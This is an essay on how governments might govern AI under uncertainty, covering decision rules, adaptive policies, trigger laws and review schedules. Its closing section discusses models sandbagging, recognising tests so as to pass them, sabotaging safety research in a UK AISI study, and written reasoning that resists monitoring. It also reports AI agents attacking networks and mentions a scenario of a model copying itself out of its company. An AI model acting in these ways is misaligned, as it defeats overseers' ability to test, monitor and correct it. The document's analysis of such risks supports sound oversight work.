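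The main argument for the strong version is that a government can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but extinction is permanent. The harm from waiting may also be small compared with the possible loss. But a long ban would harm people too, such as patients who would have lived if AI had sped up the discovery of a drug.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the political difficulty of restricting AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license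 models and control what researchers publish. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Encryption shows that officials can misjudge a technology, but it is a weak precedent for a technology that could cause irreversible harm. If officials had been right about encryption, crime would have increased, and a later government could still have fought it.

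A ban can also make the danger worse. Grossi suggests that after Chernobyl and other accidents, money for nuclear research dried up, so the world still depends on older and less safe reactors than it might have had. With AI, a frightening incident could lead to a ban that also ends most safety research. If powerful AI then arrived anyway, mostly by improving itself, people would have only outdated methods for controlling it. This is an argument against bans that fail or that stop safety research, but it applies much less to a temporary halt that leaves researchers free to study existing models.

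### Knowing the outcome without the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim to know much more than the people discussed so far. They distinguish easy calls from hard ones. Predicting that a balloon will burst if someone keeps blowing into it is an easy call, but predicting which breath will burst it is a hard one. They consider the arrival date of dangerous AI a hard call and what it would do to people an easy one.

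*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* warns against treating an unknown date as a distant one. In 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop.

The distinction is a sound reply to anyone who wants a date before acting, but it doesn't show that the outcome is easy to predict. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI, whereas people know what happens to balloons because they have burst many of them. And when Leo Szilard warned about nuclear weapons in 1939, physicists had already split uranium atoms in the laboratory and detected the extra neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction.

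Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that engineers can judge a design unsafe before anyone builds it. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* similarly argues against Cowen that an engineer can tell that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. That is right about reactors, whose physics engineers understand. The two sides disagree about whether anyone understands AI well enough to make such a judgement, and better timelines wouldn't settle that disagreement.

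### Planning for early and late arrival

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord asks how to plan when AI with dramatic effects on the world could arrive next year or decades from now. He warns officials against picking whichever date suits them from the range that experts consider credible. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't, even though it probably won't. Officials also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are upon them, when only the bluntest responses will be available.

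Ord calculates that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast puts a 28 per cent chance on the current US presidential term, 35 per cent on the next, 13 per cent on the one after that, and 24 per cent on later ones. On that forecast, a plan that worked only in the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being useless.

Ord therefore advises governments to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. But he also wants people to keep doing work that takes years to have an effect, such as training researchers or founding a new field. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks most of the world does too little about early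 arrival, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too little about late arrival.

The two aims can conflict. American limits on chip exports to China may help if transformative AI arrives soon. But if it arrives in 2035, Ord suggests, China may have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. Planning for the whole range of dates therefore requires more than combining the measures that different people favour.

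### Three ways to choose

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing under uncertainty, and a simple example shows how they differ. Suppose a government can wait, prepare or impose strict limits on AI development, without knowing which of two worlds it is in. In the manageable world, existing institutions can deal with AI's problems as they appear. In the dangerous world, AI causes a catastrophe unless someone prevents it or contains the damage. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

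| Option | Manageable world | Dangerous world | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Prepare | 9 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Strict limits | −15 | 0 | −15 | 25 |

Preparing loses one point if AI is manageable and prevents four-fifths of the loss if it is dangerous. Strict limits prevent all of that loss but give up AI's benefits, which is not worth it if AI is manageable.

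Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, which here is strict limits, at −15. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but it also ignores them, so the result would be the same even if the dangerous world had only a one-in-a-million chance.

Under the minimax regret rule, a government chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the world that turns out to be real. A government that imposes limits in the manageable world gets −15 when it could have had 10, so its regret is 25. Preparing has the smallest worst-case regret, at 20.

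Expected value weights each payoff by its probability. If *p* is the chance of the dangerous world, waiting is worth 10 − 110*p*, preparing 9 − 29*p* and strict limits −15 + 15*p*. Waiting is best when *p* is below about 1.2 per cent, preparing when it is between 1.2 and about 55 per cent, and strict limits above that. Someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent would therefore both prepare. A risk researcher writing on Gary Marcus's blog recommends working out such thresholds first, because a probability of catastrophe matters only in relation to a particular decision.

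However, published estimates can't be used directly as *p* in the table, because they usually take into account whatever people will do to prevent a catastrophe, whereas *p* is the chance of one if nobody acts. If engineers were certain to deflect an asteroid headed for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still have to deflect it.

A single probability can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes splitting each estimate into the weight of evidence for a catastrophe, the weight of evidence against it, and ignorance. Two experts might both say 25 per cent, even though the first assigns 25 per cent for and 75 per cent against, while the second assigns 0.1 per cent for, 0.3 per cent against and 99.6 per cent to ignorance. The second expert's evidence is consistent with almost any probability.

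For the first expert, preparing has the highest expected value. The second expert's range, from 0.1 to 99.7 per cent, includes both thresholds, so any of the three options could be best. She could use maximin or minimax regret instead, or try to learn more before making a choice that would be hard to reverse. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as how likely the catastrophe is.

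### Whether preparation works

The case for preparing depends heavily on its assumed payoff of −20 in the dangerous world. If preparation mostly fails and the loss there is 90, strict limits become the best choice under minimax regret, as they already were under maximin. Preparing then has the highest expected value only when *p* is between about 9 and 21 per cent. Someone who puts the danger at 50 per cent would now choose strict limits, and someone who puts it at 5 per cent would wait.

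Even a partial failure of preparation can change the answer. Minimax regret favours limits once preparation leaves a loss of more than 25. If it leaves a loss of 50, preparing has the highest expected value when the probability of danger is between about 2 and 32 per cent. People who agree on that probability can therefore still disagree about policy, because they disagree about how well preparation would work.

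Preparation has worked reasonably well in cybersecurity. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe, people responded with safer browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. For years, free tools have been able to find software flaws far faster than any person, and they have become important to defenders. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

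It is much less clear that preparation would work against an AI that people had lost control of. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to test systems on less important jobs before trusting them with critical ones, and think that AI will help people detect deception by other AI. They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, leaving time to build defences. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that last point. No past case resembles this one closely enough to show who is right, so a government might reasonably put the loss near 20 for cyberattacks and much closer to 90 for loss of control.

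Even good preparations can fail because nobody carries them out. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires Congress, many agencies and local bodies to work together, which the American government does badly. In May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. Officials can also prepare for the wrong thing, as Britain's did before Covid. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls for "radical efforts to preserve optionality", so that governments would still have choices if their first plans turned out wrong.

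The table also generously assumes that strict limits work perfectly. If they left a loss of more than 20 in the dangerous world, preparing at its original payoffs would be better in both worlds. If premise 3 is true and nobody can impose such limits, only waiting and preparing remain. Preparing then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of danger is above 1.2 per cent, or above about 9 per cent if preparation mostly fails. Premise 3 would therefore make preparation more important, and it doesn't support the claim that AI can't be governed, if governing AI means limiting its harm.

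## Policies built to be revised

A government that prepares for AI without knowing what is coming will get some of its preparations wrong, so it needs to be able to correct them easily. Adaptive governance means designing rules and institutions from the start so that officials revise them when kinds of evidence specified in advance come in. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) traces the idea to environmental policy, where rigid management had failed to protect ecosystems.

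An adaptive policy needs a rule that applies now, a way to measure whether the rule still works, a date or result that forces a review, and someone with the legal power to make changes. For example, an adaptive law on companion chatbots for children might require age checks today, fund a yearly survey of children's mental health, and oblige a named regulator to tighten or drop the checks if the results pass certain levels. A government that waits and sees would instead make no rule and collect no evidence. One that improvises would pass a law after a scandal, using whatever facts the scandal revealed. Under anticipatory regulation, officials would predict the harm and write detailed rules to prevent it.

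Anticipatory regulation can prevent a harm completely if the prediction behind it is right. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments have been terrible at such predictions. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Adaptive governance also takes some foresight, because officials have to decide what to measure, but they can correct a bad choice at the next review.

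### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision making is a way to find policies that do acceptably well across many futures. Lempert and colleagues begin by listing four things:

- the actions that decision-makers could take soon;
- the uncertainties outside their control;
- the measures that different people would use to judge the results;
- the possible relationships through which actions and uncertainties produce those results.

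A program combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each pairing one guess about how the world works with one policy that people have suggested. Analysts compare how the policies perform and use the computer to search for conditions in which a promising one does badly, including conditions that people would rather ignore. They then change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again.

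Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. They tested staying the course, cutting pollution slightly faster and a crash effort, and found that no fixed policy was robust. Next they tried setting milestones and looked for the future in which that worked worst. They ended up with a "safety valve", which *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes as a way to ensure that emissions fall without the cost getting too high. They then searched for futures in which the safety valve would fail.

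Analysts could do a similar exercise for AI without having to say which future is most likely. They might start with a rule that the government tests every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The rule works if danger grows with the size of the training run. It fails if companies learn to get the same abilities from much less compute, so the analysts let a regulator add models based on what they can do. This fails if the regulator can't measure abilities, so the analysts add a budget for testing. It also fails if the companies win the regulator over, so the analysts require the regulator to publish its reasons and submit to outside review.

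The results depend on the relationships built into the program. Water managers have physical models of rivers, and in 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation worked with RAND to test plans for the Colorado River in this way. There is no comparable model of how AI companies, criminals and governments respond to one another. An analyst could still generate a million AI futures, but all of them would follow from a handful of assumptions. The exercise is therefore more useful for finding ways a policy could fail than for showing that it will work.

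### Comparing plans before a crisis

For AI, robust decision making is still mostly a proposal. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies its reasoning to AI companies' own safety policies, without running simulations. He credits the policies with clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but objects that they deal with one hazard at a time and assume that prevention will work. They don't cover what happens if, for example, a cyberattack disables a laboratory's biosafety controls, or a model copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself. The developer, the cloud provider and the government would each have to respond without knowing what the others planned to do.

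Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file a plan for each. Each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do, and what money and staff it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut down a server. Exercises and real incidents would show which scenarios and plans needed changing.

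He supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation. When players didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. He attributes this to uncertainty about what the other players would do. A registry would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't show where the threshold was, so it might help less than the comparison suggests.

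Companies could also file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. Mengesha would make them post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Industry could try to keep awkward scenarios off the list, and officials could try to add ones that would expand their powers, so he wants an independent panel with rotating members to choose the scenarios. Nobody has tried the registry yet. He includes among his precedents the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report disease outbreaks quickly, but notes that countries' ability to carry them out lags behind their promises.

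### Deciding in advance when to switch

An official also needs to know when to replace one measure with another. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a method for this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They advise planners to form a long-term vision, commit to some actions now and set up a framework to guide later ones. The steps are roughly these:

1. Work out the conditions under which the current policy would stop meeting its goals, known as its adaptation tipping point.
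2. Do the same for every measure that could replace it.
3. Draw the possible sequences as a map, which Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, compare to a metro map, with points where planners can change from one line to another.
4. Choose first actions that keep several routes open.
5. Choose signposts to monitor, and decide which readings mean that it is time to switch.

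London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, is the best-known example. The Thames Barrier has protected the city since the early 1980s, but the sea will eventually rise too high for it, and nobody knows how fast that will happen. The Environment Agency's plan, published in 2012, sets out measures for different amounts of sea-level rise rather than relying on one forecast. The measures range from raising walls and banks to building a new barrier, and the agency worked out which could follow which. The plan allows for extreme tides up to 2.7 metres higher. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the whole plan every ten years.

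The tipping points in such a plan are amounts of sea-level rise rather than dates. Suppose a measure fails after 90 centimetres of rise and its replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, work has to start at 60 centimetres. If the sea rises faster, work has to start sooner, but the order of the measures can stay the same. The planners need to estimate the rate roughly, but they don't have to know in 2012 what the sea level will be in 2100.

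The agency has already changed its schedule. In 2023, after the first ten-year review, it announced that defences upriver of the Barrier would have to be raised by 2050, 15 years earlier than planned. It has not yet had to make the biggest switch, to a new or rebuilt barrier, which it expects to need by about 2070. Officials have therefore shown that they can bring work forward when the evidence changes, but not that they will pay for the most expensive step on time.

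A map for AI might look like this. The measures and tipping points are only an illustration.

| Measure | Works until | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report test results to the government | Models can attack a company's network without help | Independent testing before release |
| Independent testing before release | Models are dangerous even when only the developer uses them | Inspection of training and internal use |
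| Inspection of training and internal use | Models improve faster than inspectors can test them | Limits on the pace of training |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face this year, so a government starting today would probably begin in the second row. Scenarios can help it estimate how long the measures in each row might be enough. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* summarises the OECD's scenarios to 2030, in which progress plateaus, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD doesn't give them probabilities, and says that current evidence can't rule any out. Independent testing might be enough until well after 2030 if progress levels off, but if progress accelerates, a government might need the measures in the last row within months.

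Sea levels are much easier to track than AI abilities. The sea won't rise half a metre between two reviews, but a new model could take a government past two tipping points at once. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* therefore recommends reviews every three or six months, and controls that take effect automatically when certain abilities or incidents appear. With a four-month doubling time, models' time horizons would still almost triple between half-yearly reviews. The paper's framework is also an untested proposal.

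### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to build the ability to regulate AI now and put off most of the regulating. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
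3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait for the technology to arrive.

Someone who accepts premise 1 of the argument against governing AI already accepts most of the second assumption. Winter and Bullock draw the opposite conclusion from it: because governments don't know which rules they will need, they should acquire the information, staff and legal powers to write good ones quickly. They recommend the following measures:

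- Companies would report sensitive details, such as safety test results and how they protect their models, to a government office in confidence, and publish whatever wouldn't help their competitors. Independent auditors would later check that they were following their own safety plans.
- Employees could warn the government about serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law. SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, gives specific protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk only to staff whose work involves managing such risks.
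- Regulators, rather than legislatures, would define terms such as "frontier model", because they can update a definition faster.
- Governments would pay for many more tests of frontier models and hire the experts to run them. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.
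- The American government would write voluntary standards to protect model weights from theft, and could make compliance a condition of grants and contracts.

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. The claim is convincing for reporting requirements. By their account, a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. None of the AI companies objected to the basic idea, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump took office. Winter and Bullock admit that audits would be a somewhat greater burden, and in announcing the essay they also grant that some safety measures do slow innovation.

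Winter and Bullock's claim is weakest for security. To protect weights from a foreign intelligence service, a company would probably have to restrict which employees can see its models and code, and that would slow down research. Winter and Bullock limit this burden by making the standards voluntary, but a company that doesn't want government money can then ignore them.

They think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on such measures. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. But political capital is harder to find than money, which a government can borrow. By their own count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bill to protect whistleblowers may displace a bill to fund testing.

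Libertarians worry that agencies with new powers will look for reasons to use them. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says he can't promise this won't happen, but expects companies to prefer competent regulation to whatever a panicking government might impose. Winter and Bullock would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They accuse the American government of misusing such powers to punish Anthropic over a military contract, but would want it to have similar powers in a real emergency.

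### Starting light or starting strict

Keeping options open can also become an excuse for delay. Winter and Bullock say governments should regulate if the need becomes clear, but they don't say what evidence would show that need. Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act before the evidence is complete. They point out that when harm spreads from one system to the next, as in a pandemic, the damage from delay multiplies, while the losses from acting early often only add up.

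In an example with invented payoffs, AI is equally likely to turn out manageable or dangerous, and a government finds out which after two years.

| Policy | Manageable | Dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules, never changed | 10 | −50 | −20 |
| Light rules, tightened after two years if needed | 10 | −15 | −2.5 |
| Strict rules, never changed | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Strict rules, relaxed after two years if possible | 6 | 0 | 3 |

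Being able to revise the rules improves both starting points. If the government can revise them in either direction, it should start strict. But Winter and Bullock think that rules tend to stick once they are in place. If strict rules would never be relaxed, it is better to start with light rules and tighten them, for a payoff of −2.5 instead of −5. If light rules would never be tightened either, the government should start strict. With these payoffs, the case for radical optionality requires rules to be harder to relax than to tighten.

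Policies may be hard to revise in the United States. Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. They argued that Congress passes so few laws that it would have been unlikely to lift the ban or replace the missing state laws with federal ones. Their own plan faces the same difficulty, because the measures they recommend would help officials learn more about a danger but give them little power to stop it. Congress might therefore have to pass a law in the middle of a crisis.

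### Laws that lie dormant

In *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, published in the Financial Times, a law professor at Penn State proposes that legislators pass laws now that would take effect automatically if official statistics or other evidence showed AI affecting society in a particular way. If job losses mounted, one set of laws would raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich. If employment grew, another set would improve sick leave and cut subsidies to companies. Benefits and taxes could also rise gradually with job losses or inequality. If AI harmed children, another law could restrict their access to it.

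Unlike the if-then commitments that AI companies have made, the law would bind every company and could cover more than safety. It might also be easier to pass than an ordinary law. A legislator who is sure that AI won't cause mass unemployment should expect the law never to take effect, so they have less reason to vote against it. But the law's opponents would have years to repeal it.

The professor points to American states that have passed trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and rent control. Even an unmistakable trigger doesn't prevent disputes. When the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, judges temporarily blocked the abortion bans this was meant to trigger in Louisiana, Utah and Kentucky. A trigger such as "AI has harmed children's mental health" would be far easier to contest. The professor suggests that legislators from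 both parties should agree on guidance for hard-to-measure effects, agencies should monitor those effects, and courts should settle disagreements about whether a trigger has been met.

Dormant laws should work best where the response makes sense whatever caused the problem. Since 1970, an American programme has extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a set level. Nobody has to prove why people lost their jobs, because they need the money regardless. A similar law could help people who lose their jobs to AI without economists having to work out whether AI or a recession was responsible. A dormant law restricting children's access to AI would be harder to justify, because the restriction would do little good if something else were causing the harm.

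### Revision clauses in existing laws

The European Union's AI Act includes ways to revise its rules. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can change that threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission can also put a model in the category for other reasons, including its capabilities. Every year, it must consider whether to update the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It can amend the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, but changing the bans requires new legislation.

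Some of the Act's basic choices are much harder to change. The Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear when modifying a model creates a new one, with the legal duties that follow. The Act's coverage also depended on timing. According to Reuel and Undheim, the Commission's April 2021 draft had no suitable category for general-purpose models. Legislators could add one because they were still negotiating when such models took off. If the models had arrived after the Act became law, it might have been largely ineffective for them.

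The Act also leaves open how much evidence the Commission needs before it changes anything. Kolt and colleagues found this in all four of the AI governance frameworks they compared, from Europe, China and the United States. They think this discretion may be an advantage, because rules written to cover every contingency tend to fail. Their point is reasonable for risks nobody has thought of, but discretion also gives companies more room to lobby. For risks that officials can already measure, it would be safer to state in advance what result would lead to a change.

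Frequently changing rules are hard for companies to plan around. Reuel and Undheim recommend fixed review dates, published reasons for each change, and transition periods during which a company can follow either the old rule or the new one. They also worry that quick revisions will leave too little time for careful analysis, and suggest setting aside periods for it. Each of these safeguards slows revision, which is a minor problem for a list of high-risk uses but a bigger one for a rule about a model that companies will replace within months.

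A policy isn't adaptive just because it can be changed quickly. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, but the change resulted from an election rather than from any result the order required officials to monitor.

California legislators had to choose between flexibility and certainty when they drafted SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Earlier versions had a definition that officials could update more easily, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the cost threshold to reassure small companies. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it suggests that a fixed sum can quickly become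 a poor guide to what a model can do.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. The department can't change them itself, so a threshold it finds out of date will still apply until the legislature passes another law.

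## Whether warning signs can be read and acted on in time

The Thames flood plan and the dormant employment laws work only if someone measures a change well enough to act on it, a body with the power to act does so, and the action takes effect before the damage occurs. London's planners have decades to complete these steps, but with AI there may be only months, and each step is less reliable.

### Too early to know, too late to change

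In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is an example. Health experts objected when American companies began selling it in the 1920s, but they couldn't prove that it would harm the public. Convincing evidence came decades later, when most of the world's cars ran on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

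Collingridge advised people who can't foresee harms to prefer decisions they can easily correct, rather than concluding that control is impossible. Adaptive governance is based on the same idea.

The European Union's AI Act illustrates both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* criticises the law for taking over three years to pass while the technology advanced rapidly. It also warns that the same law may be premature and could lock institutions into an approach that doesn't suit the way AI develops.

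The delay between a technical change and the law's response is known as regulatory lag, or the pacing problem. It is much older than AI, but AI could make it far worse by speeding up technology without speeding up the people who govern it. Forethought imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. If technology alone had sped up, it would be as if everyone were awake for an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers might help people decide faster, but many institutions would still run on fixed schedules.

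### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger is a measurement, agreed in advance, that sets off a response. As with London's flood defences, it has to be lower than the level that people actually fear, because the response takes time. Let *L* be the time the response takes and *D* the time in which the ability doubles. During the response, the ability doubles *L*/*D* times, so the response will be ready in time only if it starts at or below this level:

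trigger = danger level / 2^(*L*/*D*)

Suppose officials decide that AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month's work for one person. The 160-hour threshold is hypothetical, but the doubling times in the table come from METR's data for different periods.

| Time the response takes | Trigger if horizons double every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
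| Two weeks | 152 hours | 148 hours | 143 hours |
| Six months | 84 hours | 57 hours | 39 hours |
| One year | 44 hours | 20 hours | 9 hours |
| Three years | 3.3 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |

A government that needs three years to act is already too late under any of these assumptions, because the best models had passed all three triggers by the end of 2025. At the fastest rate, it would have had to start before GPT-4 came out in 2023.

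A government that needs one year is also in a difficult position. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the nine-hour trigger in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The other two triggers are above 16 hours, where METR's measurements became unreliable, so officials could not have told whether GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had reached a 20-hour trigger. METR's newer, longer tasks should help, but officials who have to act on a single measurement will still want a margin for error.

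Uncertainty about the rate of progress therefore makes it hard to know where to set the trigger. Suppose a government that needs a year to respond assumes the slowest rate and sets its trigger at 44 hours, but horizons double every 89 days. Models reach the danger level after five and a half months, and by the time the response is ready, the horizon is about 755 hours. If the government instead sets the trigger at nine hours and progress is slow, its response is ready 14 months early. A 20-hour trigger reduces both errors, making the response about three months late at the fastest rate and seven months early at the slowest.

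Assuming the fastest rate every time risks false alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. A year of restrictions with no visible danger would be hard to defend in an election, and the next trigger might then have no supporters.

Responding faster is a better solution because it makes the rate matter less. With a two-week response, the highest and lowest triggers are only nine hours apart. Premise 2 is still partly true, because an adaptive policy needs a rough forecast of how far AI will advance during the response, though not of when AI will become dangerous. A government that has already written the rules, hired the staff and obtained the legal powers needs much less foresight than one that must first pass legislation.

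The formula assumes that someone knows the danger level. If the true level is 80 hours rather than 160, the response will be one doubling time late. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but companies produce models one at a time. A single new model could raise capability from 140 hours to well over 160, so even a government that can act within two weeks should leave a margin of at least one such jump.

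### How long responses take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, more than five years after proposing the Act. Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were also due in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. One reason was that the technical standards companies would need in order to comply weren't ready.

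At a four-month doubling time, models' horizons would grow 16-fold during the 16-month postponement. That growth matters less for this part of the Act than it would for a rule about what frontier models can do. A rule that employers must check hiring software for bias is useful however long a model can work on its own, so the main harm from the delay is that applicants go without protection in the meantime. Delaying a rule about frontier models that long could leave officials regulating models that nobody uses any more.

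In Illinois, AI audits start in 2028, at least three doublings after November 2026 at the same rate.

Governments can also respond late because they hear about a problem late. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, and the government did not receive a report until months later. No legislature caused that delay, and a faster one could not have made up for it. *L* in the formula therefore has to include the time it takes to notice a problem and tell someone who can act. If capabilities double every four months and a government needs a year to respond, hearing about the problem four months late lowers its trigger from 20 hours to 10.

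Companies can act much faster inside their own systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors its models at work and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the work it checks by OpenAI's estimate.

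A pause within an hour can stop an agent that is attacking a network, but it can't make a hospital patch its software or give a regulator new powers. Other institutions therefore still need to prepare, however quickly companies can act. But some dangers will leave time for only the developer to act, so it is important to know whether the developer's tests work and whether anything obliges it to act on the results.

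### What a safety test can establish

Developers use capability tests to find out what a model can do, such as whether it can spot an unknown flaw in a program, and behaviour tests to find out what it tends to do, such as whether it stays within the limits of its task.

Capability tests and behaviour tests are both better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a model breaks into a well-protected test system, it has the ability to do so, provided that it hadn't seen the answer in training. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, therefore treats the result of any one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. In behaviour tests,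 misbehaviour is a bad sign, but good behaviour may mean only that the model recognised the test.

AI models now recognize tests often enough that testers measure it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in simulations of work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. The podcast host Rodriguez (2026) says GPT-6 Astra recognizes tests about half the time.

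Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one passes one time in ten. A pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 2 per cent. Now suppose an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and then always passes, but otherwise still passes one time in ten. A pass now lowers the chance only to about 12 per cent.

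Running more tests would help if a model recognised them only by chance, because an unsafe model would eventually fail one it hadn't recognised. More tests would help much less if the model recognised every test that offered a real chance to do harm. Researchers could also judge the model only on the tests it didn't recognise, but they would need a way to tell which those were.

One way to spot warning signs is to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this has become less dependable. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on the kind of behaviour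 test that is less reliable when models recognise they are being tested.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested adding a different kind of signal, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to training loss. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wants developers to compare models by perplexity and agree on limits that no model may pass until people have better ways to monitor AI. On OpenAI's own code, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

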